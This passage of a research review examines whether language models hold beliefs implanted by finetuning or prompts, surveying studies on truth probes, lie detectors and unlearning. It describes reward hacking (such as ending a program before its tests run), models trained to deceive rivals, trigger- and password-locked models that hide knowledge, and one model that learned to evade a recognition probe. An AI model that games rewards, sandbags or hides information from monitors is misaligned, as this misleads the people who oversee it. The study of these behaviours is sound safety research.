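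Claims about attitudes may spread less well than claims about concrete facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour in downstream tasks stayed the same. Other models, trained on conversations expressing liberal or conservative opinions, did behave differently in a downstream task on gender bias, although the effect on their opinions weakened as the questions became more distant. This suggests that documents do not always implant beliefs more deeply than conversations do. Perhaps an attitude learned from stated opinions affects behaviour more easily than one the model has to infer from facts.

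A model can also act on a false claim without being trained on that claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the start. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

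Sutradhar and Roger's model came close to models trained on documents about the one fact being tested when it had to reason about causal implications or make Fermi estimates. It was worse at maintaining the claim when a user pushed back. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern with prompting, so getting a model to use a fact seems easier than getting it to defend one. The weights of Sutradhar and Roger's model contained nothing about the new fact. A network can therefore reason from a claim as if it were its own knowledge when it has learned only to treat tagged claims that way.

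Sutradhar and Roger also found that training a network on one false fact can change its answers about unrelated things. They asked their models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things, such as Hogwarts or an invented mineral called orrenite, was real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model that took its facts from a tag kept most of it. None of the three descriptions of the cake model covers this effect, because they all concern a single belief.

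In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny asked whether an implanted belief would also affect what a model learned later. Earlier work had shown that models that learn to reward hack (to earn a high training score without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before its tests run) often start misbehaving in other ways. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents the other misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result before the model learned to reward hack, by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

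By the usual tests, Jose and Stastny succeeded in changing a model's view of reward hacking with synthetic documents. The model spoke well of reward hacking, applied that view to related tasks and held to it in debate. They then rewarded it for solving coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat, and afterwards it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, the model took on those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one.

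The old link between cheating and bad conduct seems to have survived in a form that none of the tests of belief depth could detect. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened it. The belief was also a judgement about what is acceptable, which may be harder to replace than a fact such as an oven temperature. A representationalist could take the result as evidence that the old belief survived. On Schwitzgebel's account, this evidence faces the same objection as a relearning test, because the rewards changed the model.

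## Whether one belief predicts a model's answers

Slocum and colleagues scored their retrained models separately on direct questions, downstream tasks and rough estimates. If a single belief underlies a model's answers to all of these, its answers to some prompts should predict its answers to the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test, which is the most direct test so far of whether a model acts on one belief. Their standard is close to interpretationism, since they ask whether ascribing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. They leave open whether the model has the belief.

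### One hidden number

The test applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a hidden degree of belief $z$, between 0 and 1, that the answer is yes. A researcher can't observe $z$ and has to infer it from the model's responses to many prompts about the same case. For a prompt $j$ that asks the model to act ($a_j = 1$) or not, they write

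$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The number $\beta_j$ is always positive and measures how sharply the choice responds to the belief. The number $\alpha_j$ moves the point at which the model switches from not acting to acting. With $\alpha_j = 2.2$ and $\beta_j = 1$, for example, the model is as likely to act as not when $z = 0.1$, which would make sense for ordering a cheap test for a serious disease. When a prompt asks for a probability instead, the formula makes the model's reports scatter around $z$, which ties $z$ to the ordinary probability scale.

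Smolin and Wilder also assume that the answers are independent once $z$ is fixed. Under this assumption, if a model that recommends a kidney test also tends to bet that the patient is ill, it must be because both choices depend on $z$.

These assumptions have to be restrictive, because otherwise one number could reproduce any behaviour. Suppose the first decimal digit of $z$ determined the answer to the first prompt, the second digit the answer to the second, and so on. A number with 16 digits would then fit 16 answers perfectly, even if the answers were random. The formula rules this out by requiring a higher $z$ to make the model more likely to act on each prompt. If the formula still predicts the answers, that is because of some regularity in the model.

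The restrictions come from decision theory. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proved that any agent that roughly maximises expected utility must meet two conditions. Its belief must include everything it knows that is relevant to the outcome, and as its belief in an event rises, its choices must shift steadily towards the actions that turn out well if the event happens. They had to assume that the agent's preferences can depend on its action and the outcome but not on other details of the prompt. Without this assumption, an agent that believed nothing and liked whichever answer it gave to each prompt would fit any data.

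### Kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's profile and judged whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them. In the third, they read descriptions of social science experiments and predicted which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

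Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in three framings, and someone who maximises expected value would make the same choice in all three. A prompt could tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, say that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise.

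The researchers fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on new ones. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models, and $z$ accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Concordance was much lower for weak models.

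Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case a second hidden number. The reported probability still depended on only one number, while the decisions could depend on both, so this version could have detected a large gap between what the models reported and what they acted on. It predicted the answers no better than the original. Allowing curved relationships instead of the simple formula didn't improve the predictions either.

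Some of the weaker models gave answers that looked inconsistent, but the formula can explain them. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. A model that gives an event a 60% probability and then rejects a favourable bet on it may therefore have one belief and a separate bias against betting. The strongest model mostly did not show these effects.

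A model's own report of its belief can still leave something out. Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the reported probability contained everything the model knew, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. It improved them for every model on all four sets of patients. The improvement was small for most models, reducing prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. So a modest gap between what a model reports and what it acts on is normal, even when nobody has trained it to say something false.

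A model's account of its reasons is a poorer guide to what it believes than its choices are. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the formula 61% of the time. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't answering at random. So if the cake model writes 350°F into the oven code, its explanation of why is limited evidence of what it believes.

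### Applying the test after assertion training

Smolin and Wilder's cases all concern uncertain events, as do Yamin and colleagues' patient cases and Freedman and Toni's choices. None of the models in these studies had been trained on a false claim that contradicted its earlier knowledge. Evidence that a model has a single belief about Werewolf players therefore doesn't show that a model will have a single belief about cakes after assertion training.

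An invented example shows how the test could work. Suppose researchers ask three retrained models ten questions about oven temperature and give them ten tasks that depend on it, such as writing oven code. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ for every prompt, so that the chance of using 450°F is $z$. For each model, the researchers fit one belief to all 20 responses, then fit separate beliefs to the questions and the tasks. Finally, they use each fit to predict 20 new responses, in which the model behaves as it did before.

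| Invented model | 450°F in questions | 450°F in tasks | One belief | Separate beliefs | New responses predicted by one belief | By separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 450°F but acts on 350°F | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 of 20, by chance | 18 of 20 |
| Uses 450°F throughout | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Wavers throughout | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 of 20, by chance | 10 of 20, by chance |

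Using separate beliefs for speech and action improves the predictions only for the model that states one temperature and acts on the other. The wavering model is hard to predict, but a second belief doesn't help because the model is equally unsure in speech and in action. A degree of belief of 0.5 is a definite state of uncertainty, which differs from an in-between belief, where the model speaks as if one thing were true and acts as if another were.

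The example works only because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were fixed in advance. If the researchers had estimated them from the same responses, they could have kept one belief of 0.5 for the first model in the table and set $\alpha$ to 2.2 for questions and −2.2 for tasks. The formula would then give a 90% chance of 450°F in questions and 10% in tasks, matching the version with separate beliefs. They would have explained the gap by supposing that the model needs very little confidence in 450°F to say it and a great deal to act on it. This is an old problem with trying to tell beliefs from desires by looking only at choices.

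To avoid this, researchers could estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from facts that the retraining left alone, and keep them fixed for the trained claims. Smolin and Wilder did something similar when they fitted a shared version of the formula on two domains and applied it to the third, and the predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. The method assumes that retraining changes what a model believes about cakes but not how it turns beliefs into answers, and assertion training might well change both.

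If separate beliefs predicted the model's answers better than one belief did, the researchers would know that its statements and actions don't come from one degree of belief in the ordinary way. They wouldn't know whether the model was suppressing 350°F in conversation or had an access table with different information in each row. If one belief predicted the answers better, an old belief could still survive unused. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, if its actions fitted the false reports. A model that suppressed its old belief in every task would pass too.

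### One set of weights, many conversations

The question "what does the cake model believe?" could be about its weights or about one conversation. Each conversation adds its own text, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Models generate text partly at random, so a model can reach different conclusions in two conversations that begin identically.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much written reasoning affects the probability estimates of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain, had the models write five passages of reasoning about each case, and sampled five estimates after every passage. About half of the variance in the estimates for a given case depended on which passage came before them. In a further experiment with all 16 prompts, responses that followed one passage were usually best at predicting other responses after the same passage,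 but they also predicted responses after a different passage about the same case better than chance. The weights seem to give a model a general leaning, which its reasoning can make more definite or change. These figures come from only two models, neither among the strongest.

This variation could mislead anyone testing a retrained model. Suppose the cake model settles on 450°F in 70 conversations out of 100 and on 350°F in the other 30, and within each conversation uses the same temperature in its reply and its code. A researcher who randomly paired replies from some conversations with code from others would find a mismatch in about 42% of pairs, and might report that the model says one thing and does another. To avoid this, the reply and the code have to follow the same passage of reasoning. Whether the belief has changed would then have a clear answer in each conversation, but for the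 weights there would only be the proportion of conversations in which it has changed.

### Gemini told that it is Qwen

A prompt can change what a model appears to believe without any training. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then described itself as Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop.

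The researchers had also given Gemini other fictional roles for comparison, including a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about itself, it nearly always dropped the character and said it was Gemini. In the Qwen role, it kept saying it was Qwen, and returned to its own identity only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training.

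Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. They rejected the possibility that Gemini was only obeying its system prompt, because the wording mattered. When the prompt said "Pretend you are" Qwen, Gemini resumed its own identity as soon as they told it to stop. They report, less formally, that prompts using obviously fictional characters or political figures didn't have the lasting effect either.

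This comparison is weak evidence of a change in belief, because an instruction to stop role-playing applies to a model that was asked to pretend but not to one that was simply told it is Qwen. A perfectly obedient model would keep calling itself Qwen even if its beliefs had not changed. Actions would be better evidence. For example, researchers could ask Gemini for code that connects to the company that made it and see whether it writes Google's address or Alibaba's. If it wrote Alibaba's, and also drew other conclusions that follow from being Qwen, a change of belief would be more plausible.

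The effect also ran in only one direction. With an empty system prompt, Smith and colleagues couldn't easily get Gemini to act as Qwen. The weights favour the Gemini identity, and a conversation that begins with the false prompt departs from it. The weights fit the definition of suppression, because the old belief is still there and returns under the right conditions. The conversation fits it poorly, because the model may have no more reason to doubt its system prompt than a new employee has to doubt the job title on her contract. So the belief could be neither concealed nor changed in the weights, which nobody altered, but changed in the conversation.

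### Beliefs that move with the conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something similar in a model's activations. They trained a truth probe on answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed existing conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, and in another, a chatbot came to call itself a god. The probe still sorted answers about basic science much as before, but its sorting reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. For example, it now classified "yes" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences).

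Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's output switched back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, and a model that sincerely believed one side would hardly change its mind with every speech. Yet the probe's output barely changed when the earlier text was a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. Similarly, Gemini treated a request to pretend as temporary and a plain statement as lasting. Models evidently distinguish open pretence from other text, so "it is only playing a role" needs to mean something more than ordinary pretending.

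Longer conversations can also change a model's actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded both a model's stated position on a topic and the action it chose in a task that implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. They then had the model debate another model or read long texts, and measured both again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often (40.0%) than its stated position (24.9%). Reading political books and documents changed Grok 4's stated positions on 27.2% of the questions.

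In one-sided persuasion, models' stated positions moved in the early rounds, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation got longer. A model's statements and actions could therefore differ partway through a conversation without retraining or any intent to conceal. Anyone testing a retrained model for this gap would need to compare it with the gap in an unmodified model after a conversation of the same length.

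Some of these shifts don't look like responses to evidence. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, the effect of the reading didn't consistently shrink. In the debates, the researchers had asked each model to take a side, so it may simply have kept to its role. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this problem by surveying models' worldviews both after a long dialogue and after only the prompt that set it up. The dialogue moved more of the answers than the prompt alone did. Among other changes, it made models less likely to endorse mechanistic explanation and more likely to endorse moral relativism.

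A model should sometimes change its view during a conversation. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best candidate among many combinations, choosing a batch to test at each step. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and, separately, from the batches they chose. The beliefs changed most at the first step, when the models began to use the data instead of relying only on what they had learned in training. Later changes were better calibrated. Similarly, a cake model that returned to 350°F after seeing the results of a hundred test bakes would be learning in the ordinary way.

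In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat, without giving evidence against them. Each dialogue used the same 20 challenges in a fixed order, such as appeals to friendship and general doubts about whether a language model can know anything. Eight models available in October 2025 and their eight successors available in February 2026 all gave way at least once. The newer models often resisted appeals to friendship, but not sceptical arguments about their knowledge. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it abandoned the fact or only suspended judgement in even one of five runs, so we can infer little from the result about how often a model would yield.

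If models sometimes abandon 2 + 2 = 4 without being given any evidence, then a retrained model abandoning 450°F after a long argument is only weak evidence that it believed 350°F all along. A fairer test would apply the same pressure towards 350°F and towards another temperature, such as 250°F, that the model has no history of believing. If it moved much more readily to 350°F, its earlier training would still be having some effect. But, as with a quick return in a relearning test, that effect might not amount to a belief.

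## What probes of internal activations show

Suppose the cake model answers 450°F however anyone phrases the question, while a probe still classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as false. This could be suppression. Alternatively, the model's activations may contain information about 350°F that doesn't influence anything it does. Or the probe may be detecting something other than truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in ordinary text, or which answer the model is about to give.

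Experiments can help separate these explanations. If a probe detects the expected answer, its output should change when the expected answer changes and the truth stays the same. If a model uses the information that a probe finds, altering that information inside the network should change what the model does. Researchers ran both kinds of experiment in 2026, though mostly on models that give false answers because they were instructed or rewarded to, rather than on models retrained to accept a false claim.

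Many of these studies evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Like Smolin and Wilder's concordance, AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A probe with an AUROC of 0 ranks every pair the wrong way round, which would be very unlikely unless it detected something closely related to the truth.

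### Truth or the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a truth probe can mislead. The prompt tells a language model a secret value, for example that an access flag is 1 and not 0. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the prompt changes what each letter means every time, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to give.

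Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on this game by giving it 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival. It lost 1 point for deceiving an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it gave every rival a false answer.

Researchers normally fit a truth probe on cases where the model answers truthfully, which here means conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true value is always the same as the answer the model should give, so the data can't show which of the two the probe has learned to detect. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. When Jayabahu applied such a probe to conversations with rivals, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, averaged over three training runs.

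Someone who trusted the probe might conclude that the model had lost the truth or learned to represent it as false. But with a rival, the expected answer $a$ is always the opposite of the true value $t$, so $a = 1 - t$. Scoring the probe against $a$ instead of $t$ swaps the two groups it has to rank, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}_a = 1 - \text{AUROC}_t.$$

A truth probe that scores 0.006 is therefore a nearly perfect probe for the expected answer, scoring 0.994. This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model.

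Jayabahu then fitted a probe on conversations with allies and rivals together, labelling each with the true value. On the same activations, this probe scored 1.000 in all three runs. It was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the expected answer. It does show that the true value could still be read from the activations.

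Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was. Probes fitted only on these models' conversations with allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. A probe may learn to detect the truth, but you can't tell from the fitting data whether it has.

Training a new probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. A single probe, fitted under one prompt and applied to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, while new probes for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt, the old and new probes were both right about every ally but scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same rivals. Researchers who train one probe before retraining a network and another afterwards could mistake such a difference for a change in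 the network. Reusing a probe can also fail. One carried over to a harder version of the game scored 0.282, where new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

Researchers usually fit a truth probe on statements about cities or companies. An ordinary model affirms the true ones and denies the false ones, so the probe might detect either what the model represents as true or what it would say. If a probe classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true in the cake model after assertion training, it could likewise be detecting a new belief or only the trained answer. Researchers could separate the two by instructing the model to assert falsehoods on other subjects and labelling those statements as false. But a probe that correctly classifies instructed falsehoods may still fail on trained ones.

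Jayabahu's game is also an easy case, because the prompt states the secret and the probe may be finding only a copy of it. In the harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe fitted on both allies and rivals was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which suggests that it found something the network had computed. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version reliably deceived rivals.

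### A cut-off in the wrong place

A model can also give wrong answers because of where it sets its threshold for answering yes. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with a single change of meaning, such as a negation. The model answered YES every time.

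A probe on its activations told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument that the researchers had left out of the probe's training data. That looks like a model that knows more than it says. But a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it outputs one, and here the answer depends on the margin

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(\text{YES} \mid x) - \text{logit}(\text{NO} \mid x).$$

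The model answers YES when $m(x)$ is above zero. Ranking the conclusions by this margin, without a probe, gave an AUROC of 0.887. The margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all of them, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model therefore ranked the conclusions sensibly, but its threshold for answering YES was too low.

Moving the cut-off recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose the new cut-off using 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining form, and repeated this for each form. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and largely preserved the order of the conclusions. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy tended to be lower the further the margins were from zero (a rank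 correlation of −0.93).

The comparison between probe and margin gives a way to diagnose a model whose answers carry no information:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should restore the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut-off | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the cut-off, or prompts that move it |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Only access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing |

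Most of the gap in the small model came from the cut-off. The probe ranked conclusions better than the margin by 0.076, so at most a little was concealed in this sense. This difference shrank to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. In another task, the model had to give an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, a result that Villuri and colleagues classify as absent knowledge.

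When asked to answer with an arbitrary letter instead of yes or no, a model with 4 billion parameters sometimes ranked conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which changing the cut-off cannot fix. Part of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. A probe given no premises still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for one given premises. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles in a sentence, such as who did what to whom, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises still scored 0.915. So the network did compute something about validity, but judging by the overall score alone would overestimate how much.

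Assertion training might also move a cut-off. A few thousand exchanges that give 450°F as the answer could raise the model's preference for 450°F by about the same amount in every question about ovens. Researchers could check by comparing cakes with pizza, which many recipes do bake at 450°F. If the model now answers 450°F for both but prefers it to 350°F by a much smaller margin for cakes, it has kept the old distinction and the cut-off has moved. This may have happened to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models, which answered wrongly in conversation but still favoured the right option in multiple-choice questions.

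The output probabilities of a model with a shifted cut-off still contain the right ranking, so the model isn't ignorant. It isn't concealing anything either, since anyone who can see those probabilities can read off the ranking. On a dispositional account of belief, the four worked examples matter most because they show an ordinary circumstance in which the model gives the right answers.

### Speaking as somebody else

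When a language model plays a role, what it says may differ from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models speak as 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that detected only present-day truth should give the two groups similar scores.

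They gave the models these characters in several ways. The lightest was a system prompt, and a stronger one was fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. The most thorough was Open Character Training, which rewards answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trains the model on its own reflections as the character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful answers that can appear after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice.

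The researchers set the average probe score of false statements at 0 and that of true statements at 1, then measured how far training moved the relevant falsehoods towards 1. They also challenged the models ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and tested whether they reasoned from the false claims. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
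|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its probe scores barely moved. When challenged, it usually gave up the false claims of the character's era, often while staying in character, but it defended the era's true claims 65% of the time. The model seems to have been playing a part. The comparison with emergently misaligned models is looser because their false claims were different, and their probe scores rose most for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them.

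Sturgeon and colleagues concede that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and their results give some reason to suspect this. After training on answers in character, the old errors stood at 0.43 on the scale from false to true. Training had moved them by only 0.05, so they must have been at about 0.38 beforehand, well above ordinary falsehoods. A probe that partly measured how often a claim appears in text would produce this result, because people once wrote a great deal about the aether. However, the truth probe's direction in activation space was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates what the character would endorse from what the character would reject, so the probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say.

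Probe scores also weakly predicted whether a model would defend an individual statement. A model defended a statement about 7% of the time when the statement's probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The relationship held for 14 of the 15 characters.

A truth probe trained on the Llama with emergent misalignment pointed in a noticeably different direction from one trained on the original Llama (cosine 0.58, where 1 means the same direction). Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each retrained model, and checked whether the original model's probe showed an equal or larger shift. For Open Character Training, the original model's probe confirmed that the character's errors had moved towards true, but not that modern truths had moved towards false.

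To test lie detectors on role-play, a researcher first has to say what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the position its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, which in practice means giving the same answer five times. This definition works for a model pretending to be Darwin, but it can't detect suppression in the cake model. That model's ordinary persona says 450°F, so this would count as its default belief whatever its activations contain.

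A probe that finds 350°F may be finding somebody else's belief. If Anna believes a red cup is blue, a capable language model answers "blue" when asked what she believes and "red" when asked the cup's real color. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, traced this ability to two separate mechanisms, one that holds the value, blue or red, and one that selects whose view the question is about. In three models, they moved the part of the activations that held Anna's belief into a question about reality, and the answer went 87% to 95% of the way to hers. The part that holds the value evidently doesn't record whose belief it is. The cake model has read many recipes, so it could sincerely believe 450°F and still represent 350°F as what most bakers think. Some probes wouldn't distinguish that from the model's own belief.

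### Recognising an answer among decoys

Police investigators sometimes use a concealed information test. They show a suspect the real murder weapon among similar objects and look for a stronger bodily response to the real one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to language models. The probe picks the answer that the model appears to recognise from a list, rather than deciding whether a sentence is true.

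To build it, Dingeto uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each option of each question, the probe takes the activations $x$ at the option's last token. It then averages the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q - 1}\sum_{j \neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\right),$$

where $K$ is the set of questions, $k_q$ is the number of options for question $q$, and $c(q)$ is the correct one. For a new question, each option's score $r_j$ is the dot product of its activations with $w$, and the probe chooses the highest. Imagine that the cake model chooses between 300°F, 350°F, 400°F and 450°F, and that the scores are 0.2, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The probe would pick 350°F. If the model's answer is 450°F, the gap between the two scores, 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, is a measure of how far the model's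 answer departs from what it recognises.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. A probe of their internal activations picked the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% for guessing. It did as well on models trained to hide what they know. Its accuracy was 85% on a model that Dingeto had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 93% on a version of Gemma that another research group had built to answer properly only when given a password.

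Having several wrong options matters because, with only two possible answers, a probe can find the correct one by detecting the answer a lying model is about to give and choosing the other. Dingeto built such a probe, and it scored 98.5%. When Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, its score fell to chance, but the recognition probe still worked.

To test whether the model uses this signal, Dingeto added $w$ to the activations at the tokens of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time. Adding random directions of the same size did this only 0.5% of the time, and adding the direction that favours the option's letter never did. The signal therefore affects the answer through a step before the choice of letter, but Dingeto doesn't claim that it is necessary for answering correctly.

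Dingeto needed a definition of concealment that didn't rely on the probe, so counted a model as concealing an answer if somebody could recover it with a prompt, a password or a trigger, without changing the weights. If nobody could, the answer counted as erased, even if further training would bring some of it back. Because this test uses only behaviour, the probe's results could have contradicted it.

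Dingeto applied an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the activations a model produces for unwanted material, to Gemma's knowledge of dangerous subjects. A probe's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% it scored on questions the model had never been able to answer. In two other models that other researchers had treated with RMU, accuracy on biology fell from 85% to 36% and from 91% to 46%. When Dingeto targeted only knowledge of cybersecurity, accuracy on biology still fell from 91% to 68%.

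A probe that finds nothing isn't good evidence that the knowledge has gone, because RMU alters the activations that the probe reads and could make them unreadable without removing what produced them. Dingeto accepts that the probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had, and gives an example of how it can fail. One model learned both to hide answers and to keep the recognition signal near zero. The probe's score fell to 34%, against a baseline of 31%, although the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when it received the trigger. Without the trigger it was right only 11% of the time, well below chance, so it must still have been working out the right answers to avoid them.

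Other methods find more in unlearned models than Dingeto's probe does. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a decoder at each layer to write out the forgotten answers from the activations. Across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, the decoders recovered information that the models no longer gave, including when a model failed multiple-choice questions. But a decoder trained to write answers may learn some of them itself, so the fair comparison is with the same decoder trained on a model that never had the information.

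In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), several unlearning methods stopped an image classifier from ever recognising one of its ten classes. For four of the methods, newly trained linear probes on the activations still identified 70% to 83% of the pictures in that class. Some of this accuracy may come from general features, such as edges and textures, that would help to identify pictures the network had never seen. The paper treats such a probe as a useful check, but not as a full test of whether the network matches one retrained without the class.

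*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) raises a harder problem for Dingeto's definition. The researchers computed the average change that unlearning had made to each layer's activations and used it to correct the activations while the unlearned model ran. This recovered over half of the lost performance on the English questions and part of it in other languages, although they had computed the correction from English data alone. The correction is a single vector per layer, which can hardly contain the answers to a whole set of questions, so most of that information must have come from the network.

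The model was concealing the answers by the general wording of Dingeto's definition, because nobody changed the weights. But by the list of methods the answers had been erased, because the correction isn't a prompt, a password or a trigger. The line between concealment and erasure depends on what counts as changing the model, so researchers can move it without learning anything new about the network. If no prompt brings back 350°F but one vector does, a dispositionalist would probably say the cake model has lost the belief, because a user can't supply the vector. A representationalist could say the belief is intact but inaccessible.

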